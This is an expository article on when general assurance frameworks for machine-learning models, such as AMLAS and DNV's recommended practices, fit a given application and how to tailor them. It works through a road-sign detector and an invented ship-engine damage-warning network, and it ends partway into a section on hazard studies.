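# Where general assurance frameworks for data-driven models stop being sufficient, and how to tailor them

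## What a general assurance framework asks for

A data-driven model learns its behaviour from data, rather than having it written out as rules or derived from physics. Examples include networks that recognise road signs in camera images and programs that estimate a patient's risk from hospital records. Where a wrong output can hurt someone, the people who build or buy the model need reasons to trust it that withstand outside scrutiny. Several organisations have published general methods for producing those reasons.

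Assurance means giving grounds for justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a talk on the methods of the classification and risk-management company DNV, takes this definition from the international standard ISO 15026-1. An assurance framework is a reusable set of claims, activities and evidence requirements meant for many applications. An assurance case is the argument and evidence for one particular system in one particular use, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Unlike a case, a framework can exist before anyone has designed the system. A hospital and a carmaker might follow the same framework and produce cases with the same outline but hardly any evidence in common.

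### Models that learn from examples

The frameworks described here mostly cover supervised learning. Developers collect n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a camera frame, and each y is its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and search for a function h that approximates f. They do this by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels.

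A single high-definition frame holds more than six million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 pixels in three colours), so nobody can list or label every possible input. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the central aim as generalisation, meaning that the model h has to work on inputs outside the training set.

Developers therefore divide their data into training data, which they use in the search for h, and test data, which they keep out of it. The model's score on the test data estimates how well it will do on new inputs. That estimate applies to real use only as far as the test cases resemble the real ones, so a claim about the model has to name an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a road-sign detector, these include the country, the weather and the type of camera. Data are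 representative when their cases are as varied as those in the operating domain and occur in the same proportions.

A reviewer can check a conventional program by comparing its code with a detailed specification. Much of the specification for a data-driven model is in the examples, so the reviewer also has to check them for gaps that the code will not reveal.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) uses a definition from MITRE, an American research organisation. It defines an assurance case as a documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and valid argument that certain critical claims about a system are justified "for a given application in a given environment". The same software therefore needs a separate case for each environment in which it is used.

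DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article on keeping assurance up to date, compares the work to presenting a case in court. Its example is the claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. DNV breaks this into smaller claims, that the vision model copes with reduced visibility and that the navigation system stays robust under those conditions, and lists kinds of evidence that could bear on them, such as simulations, robustness checks and monitoring logs. The argument explains why this evidence supports that claim. For example, test images that show light haze support a claim about fog only if haze affects the model in the same way as fog, and somebody has to say so and give a reason. If a reviewer has a specific reason to doubt that step, the literature calls that reason a defeater.

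Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how the author splits it into smaller claims. The splitting continues until each branch ends in a solution, which is an item of evidence. Other symbols record the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy.

Much of this structure recurs from one system to the next, and the recurring part can be captured in an argument pattern, a template for part of an assurance case with blanks to fill in for each system. Paterson and colleagues use patterns that mark the blanks with curly brackets. One of their top-level goals is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", where ML stands for machine learning. To fill it in, the person writing the assurance case replaces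 the bracketed text with "The object detection component" and makes the context boxes refer to actual documents, such as a numbered report on the system's architecture.

Filling in the names in a pattern is the easy part. A second symbol marks claims that still need support, and for these the author has to work out an argument for the particular system and find the evidence. Filling in every name does not support these claims.

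### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages, which run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the machine-learning component. The team can return to an earlier stage at any time, since a failed test may show that it needs more data or that a requirement was wrong.

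The journal version by Paterson and colleagues uses the same example through all the stages, a detector that finds road signs in a self-driving vehicle's video feed on British roads. The example's figures are illustrative and don't describe a real vehicle, but they show what kind of statement each stage needs.

Scoping comes first. The claim is the one quoted above, that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. These requirements mention no machine-learning metric, because they describe what the vehicle needs whatever technology ends up in it. For stop signs the engineers begin with the number of misses they could accept per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. If that number is m and the vehicle passes N stop signs in the same distance, the chance of missing any one sign may not exceed m/N. The camera delivers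 many frames of each sign, so the engineers can turn this into a requirement per frame. They also need a detection distance, which depends on the vehicle's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Three requirements result:

- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
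- SR3: the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

If the 95% in SR1 applies to each sign separately, the vehicle gets many chances to notice each one. But if a tester pools all the frames in a data set, a detector could still pass after missing one sign in twenty in every frame where it appears.

The supporting material at this stage is mostly context: descriptions of the component, the system and the environment, along with the allocated requirements. The pattern explicitly assumes that the wider safety process identified the right requirements. AMLAS does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulation to set it, and they place the argument for it in the safety case of the whole system.

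The second stage turns these needs into requirements that a developer can measure on a model. The claim at this stage is that the new requirements are a valid development of the old ones. The evidence is either a review by domain experts or a simulation in which the model meets the new requirements and the team watches what the vehicle does. For the detector, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. It combines recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its detections that are real). A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Requirement MLR1 is a score of at least 0.90, and MLR2 extends MLR1 over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the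 sign.

A score of 0.90 does not by itself ensure that a detector meets SR1. For a single class, average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds the stop sign in 90% of the relevant frames and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so its score is 0.90 and it passes MLR1. But it misses the sign in twice as many frames as SR1 permits.

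Position raises a similar difficulty. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that an overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. A safety argument needs the converse, that any position error above 1.2 metres also violates MLR1. They say the threshold must be justified against all three original requirements, and this example shows why filling in a number is not enough.

In the third stage, the claim is that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. The pattern splits this claim into four properties of the data: relevance to the operating environment, accuracy of labelling and measurement, balance in the number of samples across classes, and completeness in covering the conditions listed in MLR2. The evidence is a report justifying the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and validation results for each property.

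In the example, the team acknowledges that its data is imperfect. The images come from a different camera, so the team argues that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The images also come from Germany, so someone has to remove signs that do not apply on British roads. Trained staff draw the boxes, and someone checks a random sample of their work. The team merges the scarce wildlife warnings into one class and discards some of the speed-limit signs, which are too common.

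Completeness is the hardest property to meet. It requires samples of every viable combination of the listed features. With four levels each for rain, fog and glare and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, there are 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations before the team removes the impossible ones. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones, which raises the question of whether synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

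In the fourth stage, model learning, the team claims that the development of the model is sufficient. The evidence is the results on internal test data and a development log that records each choice and the reason for it. The team picks YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because other developers have applied it to autonomous driving. It starts from the parameters of a network used in an autonomous truck and argues that the two driving scenes share enough features. Training has a random element, so the team ends up with many candidate models, several of which meet the requirements. It compares these on missed signs and false alarms, and selects a model for which any candidate with fewer of one has more of the other. This comparison uses SR1 and SR2 directly, which partly closes the gap left by the single score.

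Verification checks whether the chosen model meets its requirements on data not used in development. The pattern includes a separate claim that verification is independent of development, because passing a test proves little if developers tuned the model to that test. The evidence consists of test results, a justification of the verification data and, where mathematically possible, formal proofs.

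Verification data should be harder than everyday driving, with combinations such as fog and a half-hidden sign in low light. The failure rate on this data therefore does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

Fog is treated separately because the vehicle's sensors perform poorly in it. DeepCert, a verification tool, models fog as a mathematical disturbance of strength ε and looks for the level at which the model fails. In the illustrative plot, the detector falls below MLR1 once ε exceeds 0.5. If the vehicle never encounters fog that thick in normal operation, the team may argue that the robustness requirement holds. Such a formal proof covers the images in the verification set under a particular model of fog, and the pattern calls for a written justification that the formal properties capture what the requirement is meant to ensure on the road. The aim, according to Paterson and colleagues,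 is to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. The value of ε cannot show this without measurements of how drivers perform in the same conditions. Formal methods also do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

The last stage, deployment, must support the claim that the safety requirements still hold once the component runs inside the vehicle. Developers trained the detector with TensorFlow, a software library, but the vehicle's small computer needs a lighter version of the library that stores the model's parameters at lower resolution. Because the compressed model may perform worse, the team repeats verification on the deployment hardware and checks the results against SR1, SR2 and SR3. The evidence includes a log of deployment assumptions, a report on the platform and integration test results. The pattern also requires a process for managing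 assumptions that prove false in operation, including monitors that detect when the vehicle has left the conditions covered by the case.

### DNV's claims-and-evidence approach

DNV classifies ships and offshore structures and certifies products and management systems in other industries. Three of the recommended practices it publishes concern data-driven models. Reading the full texts requires an account and a subscription to DNV's document service, but DNV describes their scope and main ideas on public web pages.

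The oldest of the three is RP-0510, *Framework for assurance of data-driven algorithms and models*, from 2020. DNV says it guides assessment of the development process, the model and the risks of using the model as intended. *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), a companion document from DNV, covers models built from first principles and refers readers with data-driven models to RP-0510. On a later page, DNV calls the practice "universally applicable" across data-driven applications and announces an update for early 2024.

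RP-0665, *Assurance of machine learning applications*, dates from October 2023, according to the GlobalSpec standards catalogue. The outline of DNV's *AI training course* says that it contains guidance and requirements on organisational maturity, the management of data, risk and decisions, project control, and each process in the life cycle. It also covers features of the application itself, such as performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy, fairness and human oversight. Participants learn to determine the complexity level of a high-risk application and to find out which requirements apply to their own case, so using the practice involves some selection. By comparison, AMLAS covers only requirements that affect operational safety.

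DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (RP-0671, 2023) covers the whole system. It describes how to develop requirements for each case and show compliance with them throughout the life cycle, but does not cover the management systems of the organisations involved. It distinguishes an AI component, a unit of software with a specific function, from the AI-enabled system that contains or relies on it. The summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* explains that understanding how a component's accuracy or robustness affects stakeholders requires looking at the whole system, where the component interacts with operators, sensors and other software. For example, a vision model that performs slightly worse at night is a much bigger problem on a ship without an alert lookout.

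DNV describes the process in four steps. The user first defines the assurance basis, which consists of a system description, stakeholder interests and some initial claims. The user then plans the work, focusing effort where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest. Next, the user supports the claims with evidence from testing, simulation and monitoring. Finally, the user evaluates the risks, judges whether confidence in the claims is justified, and adapts the system if it is not. New data or a change to the system can restart the cycle.

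Large systems have many suppliers, so DNV also divides assurance into modules. Each party assures its own part, and what Hafver calls assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. For example, the developer of a vision model might claim a certain detection rate if the camera delivers images of a stated quality, and the camera's supplier would have to show that it does.

DNV justifies this continuous assurance by the speed of change. Its certificates normally last three to five years, but DNV (2023) argued at the launch of the practices that each new data point could invalidate such a certificate. That claim is too strong for a model with frozen parameters, because the function it computes stays the same. It fits better for a system that keeps learning or whose surroundings change. DNV (2026) has since argued more broadly that one-time assurance is insufficient because models, data and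 operating conditions all vary over a system's life.

AMLAS provides claims already worded for each stage of machine-learning development, and the user supplies the system's safety requirements. RP-0671 instead provides a process for deriving claims from what stakeholders care about. Someone assuring the road-sign detector would find most of the necessary argument in AMLAS, but a user who did not yet know whom the system could harm would have to begin with something closer to DNV's first step.

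### Reusing an argument

Paterson and colleagues say that reusing arguments takes less effort than starting afresh and spreads good practice. Working through the six stages takes considerable effort, and a team new to safety work could easily forget to ask whether verification was independent or whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* cites the computer scientist Rushby, who goes further and argues that assurance cases have helped reduce accidents and deaths in the industries that adopted them.

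The evidence for AMLAS itself is thinner. Teams have applied it to a wildfire alert system and to automatic braking for pedestrians, among other things, which shows that engineers can follow it beyond a single worked example. Paterson and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and methodological, and their ongoing case studies will produce qualitative findings. They report no comparison of accident rates or of errors found with and without the method.

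They also warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Suppose the detector's 80 metres came from a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with one second for the system to react and braking at 4 metres per second squared. The car covers 20 metres before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. If a manufacturer then moves the detector and its safety case to a loaded lorry that can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the lorry needs 20 + 20²/(2 × 2.5) = 100 metres to stop. A detector that meets SR1 may now report the sign too late. Every test result in the old case is still true, so a reviewer who checked only that each claim had evidence would find nothing missing.

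The York group's remedy is to use argument patterns. A pattern keeps the general structure of an argument and leaves out the details of its first application, so the next user has to supply the vehicle, the environment and the requirements anew. This works if the user does so rather than copying the old entries because they look plausible. In the road-sign example, the team itself borrows German images, a substitute camera and parameters from a truck, but it writes down why it thinks each borrowing is acceptable, so a reviewer can challenge the reason.

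## Checking whether a framework fits the case in hand

In the earlier lorry example, comparing the lorry's brakes with the car's would have exposed the problem in minutes. A team can make such comparisons before it fills in any argument pattern. It first reads the framework's stated scope, then tests the assumptions the scope statement leaves out, grades the remaining uncertainty, and records whether to use the framework.

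In an invented example, a company has trained a neural network to warn of bearing damage in ships' engines. The network's input is one day of vibration and temperature measurements from one engine (an engine-day), and its output is either a warning or no warning. The ship's engineer decides whether to stop the engine and inspect it. The safety requirement is that the network misses at most 5% of damage cases.

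The company tested the network on 3,000 engine-days from diesel engines. Damage was present on 60 of those days, and the network detected it on all of them. The 60 days came from 12 separate failures, because a damaged bearing often runs for several days before anyone stops the engine. The company has not changed the network since the test and now proposes to sell it for engines that burn ammonia.

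### Reading the stated scope

AMLAS is mainly for off-line supervised learning, in which training ends before deployment. Paterson and colleagues add in a footnote that they are concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative ones, such as large language models. The engine network fits that description. AMLAS can still apply even though its name refers to autonomous systems and the network only advises an engineer. Because of this advisory role, the safety requirement depends partly on what engineers do with warnings, since a bearing can be wrecked if an engineer ignores a warning or if the network fails to give one.

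Some scope statements are more specific. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note from another company that classifies ships, has a section on exclusions. The note does not cover:

- symbolic AI, which follows written rules
- language models
- systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as an unacceptable risk
- cybersecurity, for which Bureau Veritas has separate rules
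- the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger system.

The note gives predicting marine engine failures as an example of machine learning, so the engine network is within its scope. If the company connected the warning to an automatic shutdown, the note would not cover that connection.

A team needs another framework if the one it is considering excludes its type of model. If the framework leaves out only part of the work, the team can still use it but has to cover that part by other means. DNV's RP-0671, for instance, leaves out management systems, so a case that follows it could show that the engine network works as required without showing that anyone at the company is responsible for investigating a missed failure.

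DNV calls RP-0510 "universally applicable", but the phrase refers only to "a wide spectrum of data-driven applications", and the same description mentions classical AI in particular. The phrase is also more plausible for the practice's activities than for their results, since any team can ask whether its data are representative, but a team working on ammonia engines may find that it has no data.

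### Testing the unstated assumptions

A model can be within a framework's scope and still be a poor fit, because the framework's claims also depend on facts about the application. The claims described in the previous section rest on at least seven assumptions.

1. The model has a fixed use. Without one, the top-level claim, that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, has no definite meaning. Bureau Veritas recommends a document that sets out the system's tasks, intended domain, limits and foreseeable misuses. The assumption fails if the team cannot complete that document, or if users can give the model new tasks.

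2. Somebody can state the hazards and the acceptable risk. AMLAS takes both from the wider safety process, so without them the team has nothing from which to derive the model's requirements, and the claim that those requirements are valid fails. One warning sign is a threshold that nobody can trace to a possible harm, especially if it sits just below the score that the model happened to achieve.

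3. Representative and correctly labelled data exist. If they do not, the claim that the data are sufficient fails, and the test scores lose their meaning with it. Signs include missing records of where the data came from and experts who label the same case differently. Bureau Veritas recommends that training data represent real conditions "as far as possible", so a team can follow the guidance and still have unrepresentative data. Its sample records include an image set taken mostly in daylight and a ship-tracking set with few small vessels.

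4. The test cases are numerous and independent. Otherwise the verification claim may be true of the test set but support little beyond it. The sign is a large number of records from a small number of events, patients or machines. Bureau Veritas recommends that the training set share no instances with the other data sets. This rule would not catch a bearing failure that contributed its Monday to the training data and its Tuesday to the test data, since the two days are different instances.

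5. Conditions in use resemble those in the test. If they differ, the claim that the model still meets its requirements after deployment loses its support. A new sensor, a new group of users or readings outside the tested range should all raise the question. Bureau Veritas lists a new operational environment among the changes that may require a fresh risk assessment.

6. The model does not change after testing. Evidence about one version does not automatically support a claim about the next, so an update puts the verification claim in doubt even if nothing else has changed. The team should compare the version number in the case with the one in service, and find out whether a supplier can update the model without telling the operator.

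7. People can explain the model's behaviour, or the argument does not need them to. A claim about how often the network misses damage can rest on tests alone. But suppose the company argues that the network will work on an untested engine because it responds to the bearing and not to the engine's load. This inference fails unless somebody can show what the network responds to. The sign is a statement about why the model gives its outputs, with no evidence behind it.

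### Grading the system with INSYTE

Few of these questions have a clear yes or no answer, but classifying the whole system can show which need the most work. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) propose a classification in *INSYTE* with eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. They developed it because the usual single scale, the level of autonomy, combines too many things. For example, a Level 3 car on one automotive scale has a human ready to take over, while a Level 3 ship on a maritime scale has no one in that role. A low level of autonomy can also make a system look low-risk even when its surroundings change quickly.

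The table summarises both ends of each scale, with a suggested level for the engine network.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 | Engine network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Written rules define all behaviour | Developers give mostly high-level objectives | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | Works only where nothing is uncertain or changes | Adapts in advance to many foreseen changes, copes with unforeseen ones and learns from them | 0 |
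| Breadth of functionality | One type of task or output | Many types, with variants | 0 |
| Depth of functionality | One routine step | Many very complex steps | 1 |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else in the environment | Unlimited types of element and interaction | 2 |
| Environmental dynamism | Negligible change during operation | Change is high in at least two of frequency, speed and size | 2 |
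| Independence from intervention | Needs continuous human intervention | Needs none in any intended context | 1 |
| Independence from oversight | Needs continuous monitoring | People audit it only after accidents and incidents | 2 |

Users of INSYTE rate a system, as they intend to deploy it, on eight axes with six levels each. They record their reasons in an online worksheet and plot the levels on a chart. The network gets a 3 for underspecification because it learned most of its behaviour from labelled data, and a 1 for independence from intervention because it only informs a human decision.

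*INSYTE*'s developers designed the classification partly to help with safety engineering and assurance, according to its University of York web page. High levels point to particular assumptions to check. Breadth makes it harder to specify the model's use, and a diverse environment makes representative data harder to collect. In a dynamic environment, conditions are more likely to come to differ from those tested. A system at the top level of adaptiveness keeps learning, so the tested version may soon be out of date.

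The dimensions of independence show who might catch an error. The engine network is rated level 2 for oversight because the engineer checks the engine mainly when the network issues a warning. If the network misses damage, it issues no warning, so nothing prompts the engineer to look. The safety requirement limits this very error, and describing the network as "only advisory" could easily hide it.

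INSYTE has no pass mark, and adding up the eight levels would not produce one, because the levels only rank systems within each dimension. A step from 1 to 2 in breadth may not matter as much as the same step in dynamism. Porter and colleagues had sixteen researchers and practitioners, one of them from the maritime sector, try the framework in two rounds. These trials mainly assessed its usability and usefulness, and did not test whether the levels predict how hard a system is to assure.

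A more serious limitation for the engine example is that INSYTE describes a system and its surroundings, but not how much evidence anyone has about them. The ammonia version does the same task with the same network and the same engineer, so it would probably get the same eight levels.

### Finding the uncertainty in the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look at the evidence and the argument directly. They begin with a condition for calling a model M acceptably safe. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the stated assumptions about the operating domain, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the model's output for i meets the safety guarantee. The condition is then

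P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion and the probability takes account of how often each input occurs in operation. For the engine network, if the inputs are days with damage, AC is 0.95.

Nobody knows exactly how often each input will occur, so developers estimate the failure rate from a sample, usually giving each test case the same weight. Burton and Herd call the difference between this estimate and the actual failure rate in operation the assurance gap. Suppose a camera system fails on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night-time images. If 90% of the test images are from daytime, the estimated failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If half the images in operation are from night-time, the actual rate is 5.5%, even though every test result was correct.

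The camera's gap would be easy to correct, because a team could find out how much of the time it is dark. Other gaps are harder even to describe. To separate them, Burton and Herd use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow:

- Level 1 is chance variation in the world, which a variance can express.
- Level 2 is uncertainty about a probability, which a confidence interval can express.
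- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid.
- Level 4 is doubt about whether anyone knows the relationships that produce the outcomes.

The uncertainty at any level may be mild or severe, or there may be too little information to judge, which Burton and Herd call ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. A larger test set can narrow a confidence interval at level 2, but it does not help at level 4 if all the new data come from the wrong kind of engine.

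Burton and Herd apply this scheme to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. They look separately for doubts about the context of a claim, the evidence for it and the inference that connects them. Some of these doubts concern a runtime monitor, a separate check on inputs or outputs during use that triggers a fallback. Here the monitor has to detect out-of-scope inputs, those outside the conditions for which the team tested the model.

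| Claim | Reason for doubt | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The team has defined the range of inputs well enough | Nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian | Detect every obstacle, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations in use |
| The safety requirements are complete | The properties the team measures may not cover the weaknesses that cause harm | Analyse the safety effects of errors found in testing |
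| The monitor is sufficient: context | Without a clear range of inputs, nobody can say which ones are out of scope | As for the range of inputs |
| The monitor is sufficient: evidence | Out-of-scope inputs are rare and hard to define, so the monitor's success rate is hard to measure | Dedicated tests, including synthetic data |
| The monitor is sufficient: inference | Out-of-scope inputs may not be what causes most failures | Experiments on how often such inputs occur and whether they cause errors |

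The first remedy in the table is probably the most useful, because it changes the task. A vehicle that stops for any obstacle does not need a complete definition of a pedestrian. It will also stop for some things it could safely have driven over, so the company gives up some performance in exchange for a claim it can support.

Burton and Herd also consider which systems people can assure at all. They think continued work on the assurance argument may eventually give enough confidence if people understand the system well, even when its environment and task are uncertain. The same may be true of an opaque model, whose outputs nobody can trace to reasons a person can check, if its task is well defined and fairly simple. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable" with current methods.

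Their article is theoretical, and they reached this conclusion by analysing an argument rather than by comparing cases that succeeded with cases that failed. They cite one encouraging example, a simple function whose developers could determine the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. They say the field still needs better ways to define the complexity of a task or environment. Until those exist, a team has to use its own judgement to decide how complex its system's task and environment are.

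Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still find gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extending the conventional methods and say that a combination of extensions may narrow the gaps.

### Reaching a verdict

The check ends in one of four verdicts:

- Use the framework as it stands if every assumption holds and the team can point to a reason for believing each one.
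- Tailor it if an assumption fails but the team can reword a claim or obtain different evidence, so that the top-level claim still has support. Tailoring means changing a framework's claims or evidence requirements for a particular use, with recorded reasons.
- Narrow the use if the assumptions hold for only part of what the company proposes.
- Do not rely on the framework if nobody can say what the claim should be, or if the team has no realistic way to get evidence for it.

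If the assumptions lead to different verdicts, the strictest one applies to the use as proposed. The team can then change the proposal and repeat the check. The last verdict means only that following the framework would not justify confidence that the system is safe, not that the system is dangerous.

Burton and Herd suggest restricting the system's environment and task at first, then lifting the restrictions gradually as observations from operation reduce the uncertainty. The team repeats the assurance process each time it lifts a restriction. If the observations contradict an assumption, the operator may have to tighten the restrictions or take the system out of service.

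### The engine network on diesel engines

The network's use is fixed, since it does one task for one kind of user. The company has also stated an acceptable risk of 5%, but it needs to explain why that is low enough, given what a missed case can do to a ship.

The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, like the one for the road-sign detector. Without that limit, a network that issued a warning every day would have met the requirement by catching all 60 days with damage, but it would have raised 2,940 false alarms, and engineers would soon have started ignoring the warnings. The team should also decide whether a "damage case" is a day or a failure, because a network could miss several days of damage and still catch the failure in time.

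The healthy labels may be less reliable than the failure labels. Suppose engineers opened the engine after each of the 12 failures and confirmed the damage, but nobody opened the engines labelled healthy. Some of the 2,940 days labelled healthy may then include damage that neither the crew nor the network noticed. In that case, the team could claim only that the network missed none of the known cases. To check the labels, the team could inspect a sample of the bearings labelled healthy.

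The test cases are not independent, because days from the same failure share an engine, a bearing and probably a cause. So 60 days from 12 failures are weaker evidence than 60 days from 60 failures would be. The team needs to count failures as well as days, and look for more failures or another kind of evidence.

The other assumptions hold as long as the company does not update the network and sells it only for the same types of diesel engine, with the same sensors and a similar range of loads. The argument can then rest on tests, without explaining how the network recognises damage. Most of the remaining uncertainty is at Dow's level 3, where better evidence can reduce it. The verdict is to tailor the framework. If the company also wanted to sell the network for diesel engines unlike those in the test, it would first have to narrow the use to the types it had tested.

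### The engine network on ammonia engines

The network is still within the scope of AMLAS and the Bureau Veritas guidelines, and it still has one fixed task. A reviewer who read only the scope statements would see no difference between the two proposals.

The differences begin with the data, since none of the 3,000 engine-days came from an ammonia engine. The test set therefore doesn't represent the new use, and it contains no relevant cases whose independence the team could check. The team also doesn't know whether conditions in use will resemble the test. A change of fuel might alter how bearings wear, how a healthy engine vibrates, or both. The network might issue constant warnings if healthy ammonia engines vibrate more than diesel engines, or no warnings if the signs of damage are different. The 5% limit also needs a new justification, because the company chose it based on the consequences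 of a failure on a diesel ship.

The company could argue that bearing damage produces the same vibrations whatever the fuel, and that the network has learned to recognise them. Unlike in the diesel case, it would then have to show that the vibrations are the same, and that the network responds to them and not to some feature of diesel engines that happened to accompany damage in the 12 failures. If the network is opaque, the company cannot show the second of these by examining how the network reaches its outputs. The assumption about explanation therefore fails here, even though the network is the same one for which it caused no trouble on diesel engines.

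Retraining the network on ammonia data would not make the old case valid either, because the diesel test results would not apply to the retrained model. The company would also still need ammonia failures to test it on.

In Burton and Herd's terms, the uncertainty is now severe (level 4), because nobody on the team knows how the fuel, the wear and the measurements are related. The task is still fairly simple, so this is not the hopeless combination they describe, but the team cannot yet support the claim. The company should not rely on the framework for its proposed use.

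The company could propose something narrower, such as installing the network on a few ammonia-fuelled ships and recording its outputs while the crews keep to their normal inspections, so that no decision depends on a warning. It would then need to support only the much smaller claim that the trial does not make the existing inspections less effective. The most likely threat to that claim is that engineers see weeks without a warning and begin to skip inspections, so the company might choose not to show them the outputs.

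## New domains, where hazards and acceptable risk are not yet known

The ammonia proposal failed partly because the team had no data from ammonia engines. Even with plenty of data, someone would have to work out what can go wrong on an ammonia-fuelled ship, how much harm it would do and how much of that risk is acceptable. For diesel ships, most of the answers are known from long experience, and an assurance case can depend on them without stating them.

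### What an established domain supplies

The makers of the road-sign detector could draw on accident statistics, known braking distances, a standard score for object detectors and engineers who had assessed other driving systems. A new domain may lack all of these, and each gap leaves a claim in the assurance case without evidence.

| What is missing | Claim that becomes empty | Why |
|---|---|---|
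| List of hazards | The requirements cover the hazards | Nobody has a list to compare them with |
| Accident record | The system is at least as safe as current practice | Nobody knows the current accident rate |
| Accepted level of risk | The remaining risk is acceptable | The team can set the limit wherever its result falls |
| Agreed measures | Performance is sufficient | The team can choose a measure on which the model does well |
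| Experienced reviewers | An independent expert has checked the argument | The expert has no similar system to judge it by |

A team can fill in every box of an argument pattern without knowing the hazards or the acceptable risk, and the finished pattern looks the same as one whose safety requirements were based on that knowledge.

A good reviewer might notice the other four gaps, so the last row matters most. The *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (2013), from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, cover unusual ship designs. Under them, the national authority should know enough to judge the applicant's assumptions as well as its documents. Outside experts should have references from similar operations, but such experts may not exist for a new kind of operation.

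### Grading novelty

Technology qualification is a method for showing that a new technology will work within stated limits when existing standards do not fully cover it. DNV's recommended practice for it is RP-A203. According to DNV (2019), its purpose is a traceable path from a technology's functions to the ways it can fail and the evidence about them. The user divides the technology into parts and grades each one on two separate scales, the novelty of the technology and the novelty of its application. DNV GL's *Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guideline on 3D-printed ship parts from the time when DNV was called DNV GL, reproduces the matrix:

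| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Category 1 means no new technical uncertainties, 2 means new technical uncertainties, 3 means new technical challenges and 4 means demanding new technical challenges. Each step right or down in the table raises the category by one, up to 4. Parts in category 1 go through ordinary design checks, and the rest need further assessment. DNV GL recommends at least a simple assessment of the familiar parts too, because a new part may affect them in unexpected ways.

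In the engine example, the vibration and temperature sensors are proven technology, so they are in category 1 on diesel engines and category 3 on ammonia engines. The network counts as unproven because a test on 3,000 engine-days is not field history, which puts it in category 3 on diesel and 4 on ammonia. Some service on diesel ships would lower its diesel category to 2, but its ammonia category would remain 4. The engineer's inspection after a warning is also part of the system. It is routine on a diesel ship but moves to category 3 on an ammonia ship, even though the procedure is the same.

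Unlike INSYTE, the matrix separates the diesel and ammonia versions, because it accounts for experience with the application. In IMO's milder table, a new application adds only one to the category, but IMO also classes proven technology in a new environment as new technology. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, likewise includes "known products used in a new way" in its guidance on new technology.

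The category shows where to look, but not what evidence to collect. Sensors placed in category 3 because of a new fuel need a different investigation from a network placed there because nobody has used it before. Havtil's guidance names RP-A203 as a way to meet its requirements for qualification methods, but DNV's own specialists think RP-A203 is not enough for AI. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report for Havtil on the petroleum industry, gives two reasons. RP-A203 mainly concerns physical components and has little guidance on software. Introducing AI may also require changes elsewhere, such as an automatic shutdown where an operator used to press a button.

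### Finding hazards without an accident record

If there are no accidents to learn from, the team can look for hazards in the structure of the system. One established method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A group of specialists goes through the system part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each quantity or signal. For every deviation, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. For the network's warning, "no" means that the network misses damage, which the safety requirement already limits. "More" means too many warnings, which lead engineers to ignore them. "Other than" might mean a warning about the wrong engine on a ship with several.

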